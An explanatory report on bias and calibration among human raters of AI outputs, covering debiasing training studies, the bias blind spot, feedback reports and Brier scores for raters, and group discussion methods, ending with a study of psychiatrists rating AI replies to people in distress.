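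A general warning helps raters notice a bias more than it helps them correct it. Wilson and Brekke reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about an influence on their judgment. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), they report that awareness removed the effect in some studies, but in others people adjusted too little or too much, or the warning made no difference.

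Adjusting too much can create a new bias. After reading an excellent answer, a rater may score the next one too high because the good impression carries over (assimilation), or too low because it looks worse by comparison (contrast). Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, describe earlier research that explained contrast as a failed correction, in which people try to undo assimilation and overcorrect. Petty and Wegener point out that this explanation seems to assume that assimilation always comes first. If a rater's first reaction is contrast, she already scores the next answer too low, and taking points off to be fair would increase her error.

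Motivating raters to correct a bias doesn't help if they are wrong about its direction or size. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research suggesting that stronger incentives can make people more biased if they don't know how, or how much, they are biased, because they work harder at the wrong correction.

Distraction can also keep people from correcting a bias. *Thinking Backward*, by Gilbert and Osborne, reports four experiments on people who formed an impression of someone while their minds were busy. They often failed to allow for that person's circumstances. They could sometimes correct the impression afterwards, but did not always do so. A rater with a quota to meet might likewise choose the longer answer even though she knows that length sways her.

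### Why people miss their own bias

People see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which is called the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with their fellow students on six qualities, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them (87%) rated themselves better than average.

The students then read that 70% to 80% of people rate themselves this way, and predicted how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 thought the measures would rate them worse than they had rated themselves. Another 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

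Some of these students were probably right, since about half the students at any university are better than the typical one. But if the group was typical of Stanford, only about 45 of the 91 were better than the typical student, so at least 15 of the 60 who denied having overrated themselves were wrong.

The same researchers gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and randomly told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score considered the test more valid than their partner did. The students in these 15 pairs then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. The average rating was 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. This is a modest gap among 30 people, and it came almost entirely from students who were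 told they had done well and were judging partners who were told they had done badly.

The blind spot doesn't cover every weakness. Pronin and colleagues also surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. The travellers thought they were less prone than other passengers to biases that people seldom catch in themselves, such as the halo effect, but about equally prone to biases that people eventually find out about, such as underestimating how long a job will take. Embarrassment may account for part of this difference, because the hard-to-catch biases were also mostly the less flattering ones.

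*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main reasons for the bias blind spot besides the wish to look good. People search their own thoughts for signs of bias, although bias mostly works outside awareness. They also believe that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased. Education is unlikely to be the whole cause, since *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites studies that found the blind spot in children.

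A rater who favours long answers may trust her own choices and think a colleague who keeps choosing short ones is careless. If both attend a talk on length bias, each could come away convinced that it applied to the other.

### Practice with personal feedback

Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly had disappointing results, because people seldom applied what they learned to unfamiliar problems. Experts were also biased in their own fields. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which doctors, like patients without medical training, changed their preferred treatment depending on whether they saw the same results as survival rates or death rates.

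In two experiments, Morewedge and colleagues compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. In the video, a narrator defined three biases, actors demonstrated them, and the narrator suggested ways to avoid them. Players of the first game searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions in situations likely to elicit the same three biases. After each level, they found out how biased their decisions had been, learned ways to avoid each bias, and practised on new problems with immediate feedback.

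The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character instead of their circumstances). The second covered the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, the assumption that other people think as one does, and anchoring. In each experiment, about 240 people took a bias test before the training and another immediately afterwards, and about 190 took a third test weeks later.

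The table gives the effect sizes (*d*) for the reduction in overall bias.

| | Immediately | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 1.68 | 1.11 (8 weeks) |
| First experiment, video | 0.69 | 0.66 (8 weeks) |
| Second experiment, game | 1.74 | 1.16 (12 weeks) |
| Second experiment, video | 1.75 | 1.07 (12 weeks) |

These effects are not comparable with the much smaller figure of 0.50 for frame-of-reference training, because Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores rather than with untrained people.

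People also took a quiz on recognising the biases and telling them apart. In the first experiment, the video raised the average score from 35 to 69 out of 100, and the game raised it from 36 to 59. Yet the video viewers' own judgments improved much less than the game players' did. In the second experiment, the video again taught people more, but it reduced bias almost as much as the game did. For anchoring, which matters when raters check a machine's suggested answer, the two worked equally well.

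The researchers suggest that practice and personal feedback made the game more effective. The game also took twice as long, which might explain its advantage. However, half the players in the first experiment stopped after one level and did not do significantly worse.

The lessons carried over to some new problems. The first game taught people to handle three kinds of confirmation bias, and they also improved on three kinds it did not cover (*d* = 0.79 immediately and 0.65 eight weeks later). The blind spot shrank too, with an effect of 0.89 for the game after eight weeks. But the blind spot test asked people how biased they were compared with others, and someone who has just spent an hour learning that she is biased can easily answer correctly without judging anything better.

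Neither experiment had an untrained control group, which is their biggest weakness. Some of the improvement could come from taking a similar test again, even with new questions, or from working out what the researchers hoped to see. About a fifth of people did not complete the last test in time. Several of the researchers had helped make the games, though independent analysts checked the results.

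### A hidden test in a business school

People who know that a test is about bias may be more guarded than they are at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore hid the test. Students at the French business school HEC Paris played the first game in a voluntary session and separately, in an ordinary class, solved a business case that nobody had connected with the game.

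In the case, which is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the prize money favour racing, but the engine has failed before. A graph of the temperatures on the days it failed looks inconclusive on its own. A student who compares it with a second graph, of races without a failure, can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold weather on race day.

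Of the 108 students who solved the case before any training, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already played the training game. The trained students were about 19% less likely to make this mistake. The paper reports 29%, which does not follow from these shares. The effect lasted fairly well, since 63.2% of students trained six or seven weeks earlier chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those trained within the previous 11 days, and the difference was not statistically significant.

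Sellier and colleagues let students pick their own training sessions instead of assigning them to groups at random, and better decision-makers may have picked earlier sessions. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game might have raised their scores. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also appeared among the 50 students who had signed up for a session within a day of the case, where 50.0% of the trained students and 85.7% of the untrained ones chose to race. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but the researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

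A more basic problem with using a single case is that withdrawing was the right answer, so training that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result. The researchers tested this explanation by adjusting for how confident students were in their decisions, and the effect remained. But this doesn't rule the explanation out, because a student can be both confident and cautious.

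The experiment does not show whether training makes people overcorrect, because the students were not also given a case in which racing was the right decision. A test of length bias likewise needs some pairs in which the longer answer is better. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* takes the experiment as reassurance that training does not cause overcorrection, but acknowledges that this is one field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it.

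The students' written reasons suggest how the training may have worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 for untrained students), but not significantly more arguments against it. They may have gathered less support for their first idea without looking much harder for evidence against it. The researchers acknowledge that the students may instead have decided first and then written reasons to fit.

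A similar course for AI raters could have them judge pairs of padded and concise answers, tell them how often they chose the padded one, and let them try again on new pairs. Each rater would then learn the direction and size of her own bias, which she couldn't learn from a general warning. But she might still make many of the same mistakes, since more than half of the business students chose to race even after training.

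### Asking raters to reflect on their background

A rater's background can also shape her judgment, and some researchers want to record that influence instead of correcting it. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to explain, as they judged a text, how their identity and experience had influenced them. The researchers call this reflexive annotating. They believe that a rater's standpoint can't and shouldn't be removed, and they want developers to be able to see whose view a label reflects.

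They adapted an exercise that social scientists use to examine their own position in their research. It had three stages:

1. Workers stated their ethnicity, gender and ability (for example, whether they had a disability).
2. They noted how each of these had helped or harmed them in areas such as education, work and relationships.
3. They rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. They then reread each text, highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and explained why.

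Thirty Prolific workers took part, and five later gave hour-long interviews. The exercise took 32 minutes on average and produced two fairness ratings per worker. The study paid £9 an hour, so each rating cost about £2.40.

The workers' explanations contained information that a score could not convey. One worker wrote that the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another read it as telling her that she was not pretty enough. Neither comment was really about whether the text treated people fairly. A developer who saw only the scores might have attributed their disagreement to different standards of fairness.

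The influences also varied between texts. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of male executives, but her ethnicity when she objected to the beauty advertisement. Researchers who recorded only her demographic details would not know which of them had influenced each objection.

Some workers reconsidered their judgments. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", but later wrote that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly. Others became more aware of what they might miss. A white man said he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and another worker wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people.

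Some participants also found the exercise a strain. In the interviews, one man said that remembering parts of his childhood could be emotional, and a woman described feeling guilty about the advantages of being white. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing personal information until she was reassured that Prolific would not pass it on. Her worry was reasonable, because several personal details together can identify someone even without a name.

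Some workers withdrew from the reflection and wrote very little. One man's entire explanation was the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision not to invest more effort or emotion, rather than a misunderstanding. But confusion or haste could produce the same answers, and the researchers interviewed too few workers to tell these causes apart.

This exploratory study had no control group and did not measure accuracy, so it does not show that reflection improved any rating. There may not even be a reference rating for fairness to measure accuracy against. The worker who noticed the language requirement might have done so just by rereading the advertisement.

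The form also included the question, "How did my social identity shape this perception?" The wording implies that identity did play a part, so a worker who saw no connection might have named one anyway. One woman tagged her gender on a comment largely about people with low incomes. If the research on the blind spot is right, even careful workers can report only the influences they notice, and some of their explanations will be plausible guesses.

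Reflexive annotating is most useful when a developer wants evidence of what different communities think, or gives a representative panel authority over a decision, because in both cases the rater's background is part of what the developer wants to know. It is less useful for a rater who has to apply a company's policy. Knowing that her upbringing makes her strict about swearing does not tell her what the policy allows.

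The full exercise takes 16 minutes per rating, so few projects could use it for thousands of labels. Arzberger and colleagues suggest keeping it for high-stakes or morally complicated questions and merging the first two stages to save time. They studied only fairness and leave open whether the method would help with other qualities, such as truthfulness.

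## Calibrating individual reviewers

A rater who can't see her own bias may still be able to correct it if someone shows her a summary of several hundred of her ratings. Examination boards give examiners this kind of feedback and call it calibration, because it aims to bring their scores into line with a standard. Psychologists use the same word for the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A rater can be calibrated in one sense and not the other. She may score answers exactly as the experts do and still feel unsure every time, or she may get a third of her comparisons wrong and estimate that error rate accurately.

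### A feedback report on one rater

Sundqvist and Sandlund (2024), in *Rater Feedback*, offer a template for reports to people who assess spoken language. It comments on the whole group's results, then gives the rater's own, including how generous she is compared with the group's average. A report for Ines, an imaginary rater of AI answers, might contain these figures:

| Measure | Ines | Average rater |
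|---|---|---|
| Average score for the same 60 answers, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Repeated answers scored within one point of the first score | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Right choices where the longer answer is better | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right choices where the shorter answer is better | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Ines is severe but steady, scoring 0.7 points below her colleagues. Her main problem is that she favours longer answers. She got 29 of the 40 comparisons right, only two fewer than the average rater, but in nine of her 11 mistakes she chose the longer answer.

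Forty comparisons is a small sample. Even if Ines were right 72.5% of the time in both kinds of pair, a gap of seven or more would appear by chance in about one report in 50. At that rate, a company with 300 raters would wrongly suspect about six of them. The average rater is also a poor standard for severity, because Ines's colleagues may all be too generous, and only reference ratings can show whether they are.

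In *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, Wigglesworth (1993) used a similar breakdown for a spoken language test with two versions. She analysed whether each rater was biased towards either version or on particular criteria, and showed raters their own results. The raters then assessed another round of the test, and she compared their biases in the two rounds. This design can test whether raters correct the specific biases they were shown, and general practice is less likely to explain such corrections.

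Trainers can also use a report to start a conversation with a rater. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* describes trainees who rated certain crews in ways that did not fit their usual pattern, and suggests that the trainer tell them this and ask for their reasons. A rater of AI answers might likewise have a good reason for an unusual score, such as spotting a false claim that everyone else missed.

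### Steadier, but not alike

Training tends to make examiners more consistent with themselves without making them equally strict. *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) studied 16 raters of essays for an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the eight inexperienced raters were mostly stricter and less consistent than the eight experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent, but individuals still differed significantly in severity.

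*Facet Variability in the Light of Rater Training in Measuring Oral Performance* (Bijani and Bani Orabah, 2022) found much the same with 20 teachers in Iran who scored spoken English. Training and feedback reduced differences in severity but did not remove them. Experienced raters benefited less than new ones, perhaps because they had firmer habits.

By specifying what to look at, a shared rubric may stop an examiner from reacting to grammar one day and vocabulary the next. It is harder to specify how bad an answer must be to lose a point, so she can apply her own threshold more consistently and still be stricter than other examiners.

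In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, 11 primary school teachers became more consistent raters after training, but the measured differences in their severity grew. Their severity may really have diverged, but the method of measurement could also produce this result.

The many-facet Rasch model measures severity in log-odds. Suppose a strict teacher gives the higher of two neighbouring scores 40% of the time and a lenient teacher gives it 60% of the time, a gap of 0.8 in log-odds. If both become more consistent, those rates might move to 30% and 70%. The gap would then be 1.7, even though neither teacher had changed her standard.

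In some studies, training has improved more than consistency. Davis (2014) found that training made raters of spoken answers agree more with each other and with reference scores. The raters' severity and consistency were already typical of working examiners before the training, so they had less room to improve on those measures.

The best evidence that individual feedback can change raters' severity comes from *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment* (Huang and Chen, 2022). Huang and Chen randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive feedback once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups ended up less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group. Those who received feedback twice were also less erratic than those who received it once.

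Raters who received two rounds of feedback kept their improvement in severity, while those who received one round kept their improvement in consistency. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so it is weak evidence for any particular number of rounds. The participants were also all beginners, who may be easier to influence than experienced raters.

Most AI raters work remotely, so it matters whether training works without a trainer in the room. Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman (2016), in *An evaluation of an online rater training program*, review the earlier evidence, which is mixed:

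- Elder and colleagues retrained eight writing examiners online in 2007 and found little improvement. They blamed technical problems and the lack of contact with other participants.
- In another 2007 study, 16 examiners retrained online and 16 retrained face to face. Both groups improved, the online group slightly more. They rated the same 70 scripts before and after, so familiarity with the scripts may account for some of the gain.
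- In a third study, a mixed group of new and experienced raters scored less consistently after online training than after training in person, and were more likely to be extremely harsh or lenient.

Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017) tested online feedback for raters of an English test for Canadian immigration and citizenship applicants. The feedback let raters compare their scores with those of experts. The researchers judged it effective, though not uniformly stable. However, the evaluation came from the testing company itself.

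### Doctors who saw their own marks

Reviewers who know they are strict do not necessarily start giving more generous marks. In *“On the same page”?*, Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017) gave 16 Australian family doctors a written summary of the marks the doctors and their colleagues had given medical students over 18 months. Each doctor could use a private code to find their own figures and see how far their average was from everyone else's.

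The doctors rated the feedback 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in learning about their own leniency. But seven of the 15 who answered the survey planned no changes. One strict examiner said the figures matched his or her view of not being particularly lenient, and saw no reason to mark differently. Another wondered whether more uniform marks would be any more valid.

Afterwards, stricter examiners gave higher marks on one of the two types of case. That might have happened anyway, because people with extreme averages tend to move towards the middle when measured again. After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, the researchers found no significant effect. But only eight examiners had marked both before and after the feedback, and the adjusted analysis included four or five variables, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement.

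The researchers also report that the doctors judged their own severity less accurately after the feedback, but the published figures seem to show the opposite. The doctors rated themselves on a scale from 1 (very lenient) to 10 (very strict). Strict examiners give low marks, so accurate self-ratings should correlate negatively with the marks. The correlations for the two types of case were 0.29 and 0.67 before the feedback, and −0.52 and −0.80 after it. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scales before calculating the correlations, the doctors had learned roughly how strict they were. Any change in their marks was still too small for the study to detect.

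### Drift and repeated checks

A rater who meets the standard in January may no longer meet it in June, a gradual change called drift. Among the Australian doctors, the correlation between examiners' average marks in 2012 and in early 2013, before any feedback, was 0.42 for one type of case and 0.18 for the other. Some of the change came from marking different students and cases, but Sturman and colleagues conclude that the examiners' severity was also unstable. Bijani and Bani Orabah warn that the benefits of training may fade, and recommend continuing it.

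Eckes cites research in which differences in severity persisted within groups of raters for three years. Individual raters could still have drifted, because a group can continue to contain strict and lenient people even if some individuals switch from one to the other.

Drift in a rater's standard is especially hard to see in AI rating because the model being rated changes too. If Ines's average score rises from 3.9 to 4.5 over two months, she may have become more generous, or the company may have improved its model. To tell these apart, the company can regularly mix in old answers whose quality it has established. If she scores those answers higher than before, her standard has probably moved.

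Some testing specialists would correct the scores instead of the rater. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that retraining does not easily change how judges see a performance, and that adjusting examinees' results for their judge's severity is more practical and fairer. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's 2026 work on AI outputs takes the same approach. However, a rater's severity can drift, so a correction calculated in January may be wrong for scores given in June.

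More frequent feedback might catch drift sooner, but writing an explanation for every practice answer takes a lot of work. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, proposes a system that requires less. Software picks some answers from the normal workload, and a group of raters scores and explains them as part of that workload. The system summarises their scores and explanations, then gives the same answers to the other raters, who see the summary immediately after rating.

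In two experiments, newly trained raters received such feedback on about a quarter of their answers and became more accurate than raters without it. A structured form listing an answer's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation. This is encouraging for AI projects, which already collect many ratings of the same output. But if the first group of raters favours long answers, everyone else will learn from the feedback to favour them too, so an expert should check it for biases the group may share.

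### When severity cancels out

A severe rater still picks the same winner when she compares two answers, but a taste for length can change her choice. Suppose her score for an answer depends on its quality, her taste for length and her severity:

score = quality + *b* × length − *s*

Here *b* is the number of points she adds for each paragraph, and *s* is the number she takes off every answer. When she compares answers A and B, the difference between her scores is:

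(quality of A − quality of B) + *b* × (length of A − length of B)

The severity term has disappeared, but her taste for length remains unless the answers are equally long.

Suppose a one-paragraph answer about a wine stain deserves 5 points and a padded four-paragraph answer deserves 4. A rater who scores 2 points too low but has no length bias gives them 3 and 2, so she still chooses the short one. If she also adds half a point per paragraph, she gives the short answer 3.5 and the padded one 4, and chooses the worse answer. Teaching her to be less severe would raise both scores without changing her choice, but feedback on length could correct it.

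Feedback on tone can matter for the same reason. If a rater adds a point for a friendly opening, this affects her choice whenever only one of the answers opens that way. A project that collects only preference labels should therefore list such biases first in its reports. It has less reason than an examination board to worry about persistent differences in severity like those among the examiners.

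Severity still matters if different people score the two answers. In the example, an unbiased rater with no severity would give the padded answer 4, while a colleague with a severity of 2 would give the short answer 3. A developer who turned these scores into a preference label would record the wrong winner. Severity also affects decisions with a threshold, such as whether an answer is safe. A very severe rater may give both answers the lowest possible score, which hides the difference between them.

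### Matching confidence to accuracy

A rater could also say how likely each of her judgments is to be right. Her confidence is well calibrated if she is right about 70% of the time when she says 70%, and about 90% of the time when she says 90%. A developer could then send the comparisons she is unsure about to another rater.

People's confidence can differ widely from their accuracy. Clark and colleagues' untrained workers, for example, were often sure of answers that were no more accurate than guesses.

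The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures both calibration and accuracy. Each judgment counts as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The error is the difference between that number and the stated probability of being right, written as a decimal. The score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Some researchers add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score.

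Suppose a rater compares ten pairs of answers, says each time that she is 90% sure, and gets seven right. Each right answer costs her (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each wrong answer costs (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. Her score is:

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

If she had said 70% each time, the score would have been:

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21

A rater who always says 50% also scores 0.25, no matter how often she is right. On this measure, the first rater's overconfidence therefore cancelled out the whole benefit of doing better than a coin toss.

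The best strategy is to be honest. If a rater is right with probability *q* and states a probability of *p*, her expected score is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part penalises the rater for misstating her confidence and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second part depends on how often she is right, so she can't reduce it by reporting her confidence honestly. In the example, she lowered her score from 0.25 to 0.21 without getting any more comparisons right. Projects should report accuracy separately from Brier scores, because otherwise they could mistake better-stated confidence for better labels.

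Good calibration alone does not make a rater's confidence useful. Suppose a rater gets nine of ten easy pairs right and five of ten hard ones. If she reports 70% confidence every time, she is perfectly calibrated overall and her Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). If she reports 90% for the easy pairs and 50% for the hard ones, her score improves to 0.17, and the developer also knows which pairs need a second opinion.

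### Using feedback in AI projects

To give raters feedback on their confidence, a project needs comparisons where the better answer is known. It can plant a factual error in one answer, or use mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. The rating form also needs to record confidence separately from the usual scale of "slightly better" to "much better", because a rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better. For a choice between two answers, the confidence scale can run from 50% to 100%, since a rater who is less than 50% confident in one answer should choose the other.

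Feedback should come soon enough for the rater to remember why she felt sure, but measuring her calibration takes many judgments. A rater who is right 90% of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about one time in 14. If she judges 200 pairs a day and 5% have known answers, she will judge 100 pairs with known answers in ten working days. Her report could then show, for instance, that she was right on only 70% of the pairs where she said she was 90% sure.

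Payment can discourage honest answers. If only the rater with the best Brier score wins a prize, a rater may be more likely to win by claiming complete certainty and hoping for a lucky run than by stating her true confidence.

Raters may also learn to recognise the test items. If a rater notices an obvious planted error, or a problem unlike the rest of the day's work, she will be more careful with it, and her test results will look better than her ordinary labels. Immediate feedback makes this harder to avoid because it reveals the test items and their answers, which raters can pass on to colleagues. A project can reduce the problem by using one set of items for teaching and another, without feedback, for measurement. It should draw both sets from real work and replace them regularly.

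Many comparisons between AI replies have no known right answer. If two replies to a grieving user differ only in warmth, nobody can mark a rater's choice as right or wrong, so her stated confidence has no Brier score. The project could instead ask her to predict what share of other raters will agree with her, then check the prediction. But this would measure how well she predicts her colleagues' choices, which may reflect a shared bias.

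Recent AI projects give individual feedback without showing how much it helps. The Polish PLLuM project combined its error reports with other training, and IBM's two groups of workers differed in more than the feedback they received. A project could find out whether a report like Ines's reduces length bias by giving it to a random half of its raters, then testing everyone on new pairs.

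## Group discussion among raters, and the disagreement that remains

A rater can learn from a feedback report that she scores lower than her colleagues, but not whether she misread the rules, missed a fact or holds a different view. She might find out by talking to them. In experiments, crowdworkers who argued over disputed items corrected many of their mistakes. But three psychiatrists who held a calibration session still disagreed widely about AI replies to people in distress, and the researchers who studied them argue that pushing the psychiatrists towards agreement would have hidden a real difference of opinion.

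### Calibration, discussion and adjudication

In a calibration session, raters score the same practice items before the real work begins, then compare their scores and discuss the differences. Some projects hold the discussion after everyone has rated the real items alone, and cover only those on which raters disagree. Others leave disputed items to a senior judge, which is the quickest form of adjudication.

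*ADAPTS* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates psychiatric symptoms from recorded interviews, combined several of these methods. The clinicians who supplied the human ratings trained until they reached an intraclass correlation of at least 0.8, then held weekly calibration checks to prevent drift. A senior rater with 13 years of experience rescored the recordings with large discrepancies without seeing the earlier scores. A rater who sees scores of 2 and 6 may simply settle on 4. Blinding prevents this, but it doesn't correct the senior rater's own biases.

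The best way to handle disagreement among raters depends on its cause. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates missing context, which a project can supply, from differences between people. For those differences, it describes earlier work that made the task more specific, for instance with worked examples, and other work that had people deliberate. A long meeting is a poor way to discover that raters were missing a basic fact, such as whether a carpet was wool.

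### Why raters should write before they speak

Suppose three raters compare two answers about a wine stain on a wool carpet. Two choose the answer that recommends bleach. The third knows that bleach damages wool. She would lose a vote, but in a discussion she can explain the problem, and the others can change their minds. Discussion can also expose a misreading, such as taking "helpful" to mean "friendly".

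Discussion could make raters much more accurate. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right in about 90% of cases. If they talk, and anyone with the right answer always persuades the rest, the group is wrong only when all three start out wrong, so it is right 99% of the time. But if the other two agree with whoever speaks first, the group will look unanimous and be right only 80% of the time, no better than one rater alone.

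People may defer because the first speaker is their boss or because they want the meeting to end. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, review research on groupthink, the tendency to suppress doubts and go along with the group. In one study they cite, jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and were more confident in the result. In another, time limits led people to exchange fewer arguments and polarised the discussion.

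The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, is meant to keep the arguments and remove the social pressure. Experts write down their estimates and reasons anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary, and everyone reconsiders over several rounds without meeting. A rating project can borrow the most useful part by having raters record a score and a reason before anyone speaks, then record their final scores privately. Project staff can then calculate agreement from the initial, independent scores and see who changed their score and in which direction. If they record only the final consensus, they can't tell whether raters were persuaded by a good argument or swayed by a forceful speaker.

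### Experiments with crowdworkers

The best-known experiments on discussion among raters predate today's chatbots. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) had workers judge whether a sentence showed that a particular person had lived in a particular place, and exchange arguments without meeting. The official rules were fiddly. For example, a president counts as having lived in the country he governs, but working in a city does not count as living there.

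In the main experiment, 116 workers answered each question, wrote a justification, read another worker's argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their own. Their final answers were 71% correct, compared with 59% for 51 workers who only answered. The first group's initial answers were already 66% correct, so more than half of the gain appeared before anyone read a counterargument. Writing a justification may have made workers check the rules, although the researchers could not rule out that the extra work drove away some less careful people.

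Bad arguments were also persuasive. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Better-written arguments persuaded workers more often but didn't help them judge when to change their answers. When the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but about the same share of the changes were to the correct answer.

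To find workers who could tell good arguments from bad ones, the researchers then selected those whose own justifications used more complex language. These workers improved from 63% to 78% after reconsidering. In simulations with equal budgets, the full system with this filter reached 84%, compared with 64% for a weighted vote without arguments.

The correct answer for all 20 test sentences seems to have been "yes", because the researchers chose difficult sentences in which the person had lived in the place. Anything that made workers more likely to answer "yes" would therefore have looked like better reasoning. The experiment also needed difficult sentences with the answer "no".

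*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who disagreed and put them in a live chat. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules and practise recognising a good justification. The researchers also gave each rule a short name so that workers could cite it in an argument.

Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after live discussion, compared with 6.8 points when workers only read a prewritten counterargument about much the same set of sentences. A discussion about a sentence took nearly four minutes on average, while reading and responding to a counterargument took 14 seconds. In a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. That result comes from 12 workers and seven puzzles that the researchers designed to have one best answer.

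Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts to find out why workers changed their answers. In the sentence task, 79% of these changes happened because an argument about the case convinced the worker, 18% because the worker learned something about the rules, and 3% because the two workers agreed on what a concept in the question meant.

For a trainer, the most important results come from four new sentences that workers handled alone afterwards. Those who had taken part in discussions were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who had read counterarguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither. These differences were not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that discussion made workers better raters, although it clearly improved the answers they discussed.

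Schaekermann and colleagues allowed for questions with no right answer. Their workers judged either sentences about where people had lived or died, or whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Each worker first answered alone. The researchers then put workers in groups of three, each with one dissenter, and the group discussed the case in writing under invented names. Finally, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable".

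On the sentences with known answers, only workers who had discussed their cases improved significantly. Workers who reconsidered alone did not, nor did those who saw that others disagreed but could not talk to them. These two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, so the study could have missed a small benefit in them.

The researchers also conclude that their method discourages groupthink, because groups that had split two to one settled on the original majority's answer only about half the time. But the other half includes groups that stayed divided as well as groups that the dissenter persuaded. If dissenters rarely persuaded the others, the majority may still have had undue influence. The group was also promised a 50-cent bonus only if everyone chose the correct answer, which gave a lone dissenter a reason to give in.

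Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. But members chose these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may decide that the question was a matter of taste.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

The sentence task had written rules and an answer key, but raters of AI replies to people with mental health problems often have neither. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 such replies. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them.

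The psychiatrists first met for 90 minutes. They reviewed the rating scales, discussed what the points meant, scored practice replies and talked through their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone on eight qualities, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
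| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

A single psychiatrist's rating had an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.40 for every quality, which is poor reliability by the guideline the researchers use. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had fair reliability at best.

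The disagreement was systematic. Rater A's scores averaged 4.19, rater B's 3.76 and rater C's 3.64. The gap was widest on the boundaries scale, which measured how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI. A averaged 3.8 there and C averaged 2.1, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. C stressed that a reply could suit one culture and fail in another. On boundaries, C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

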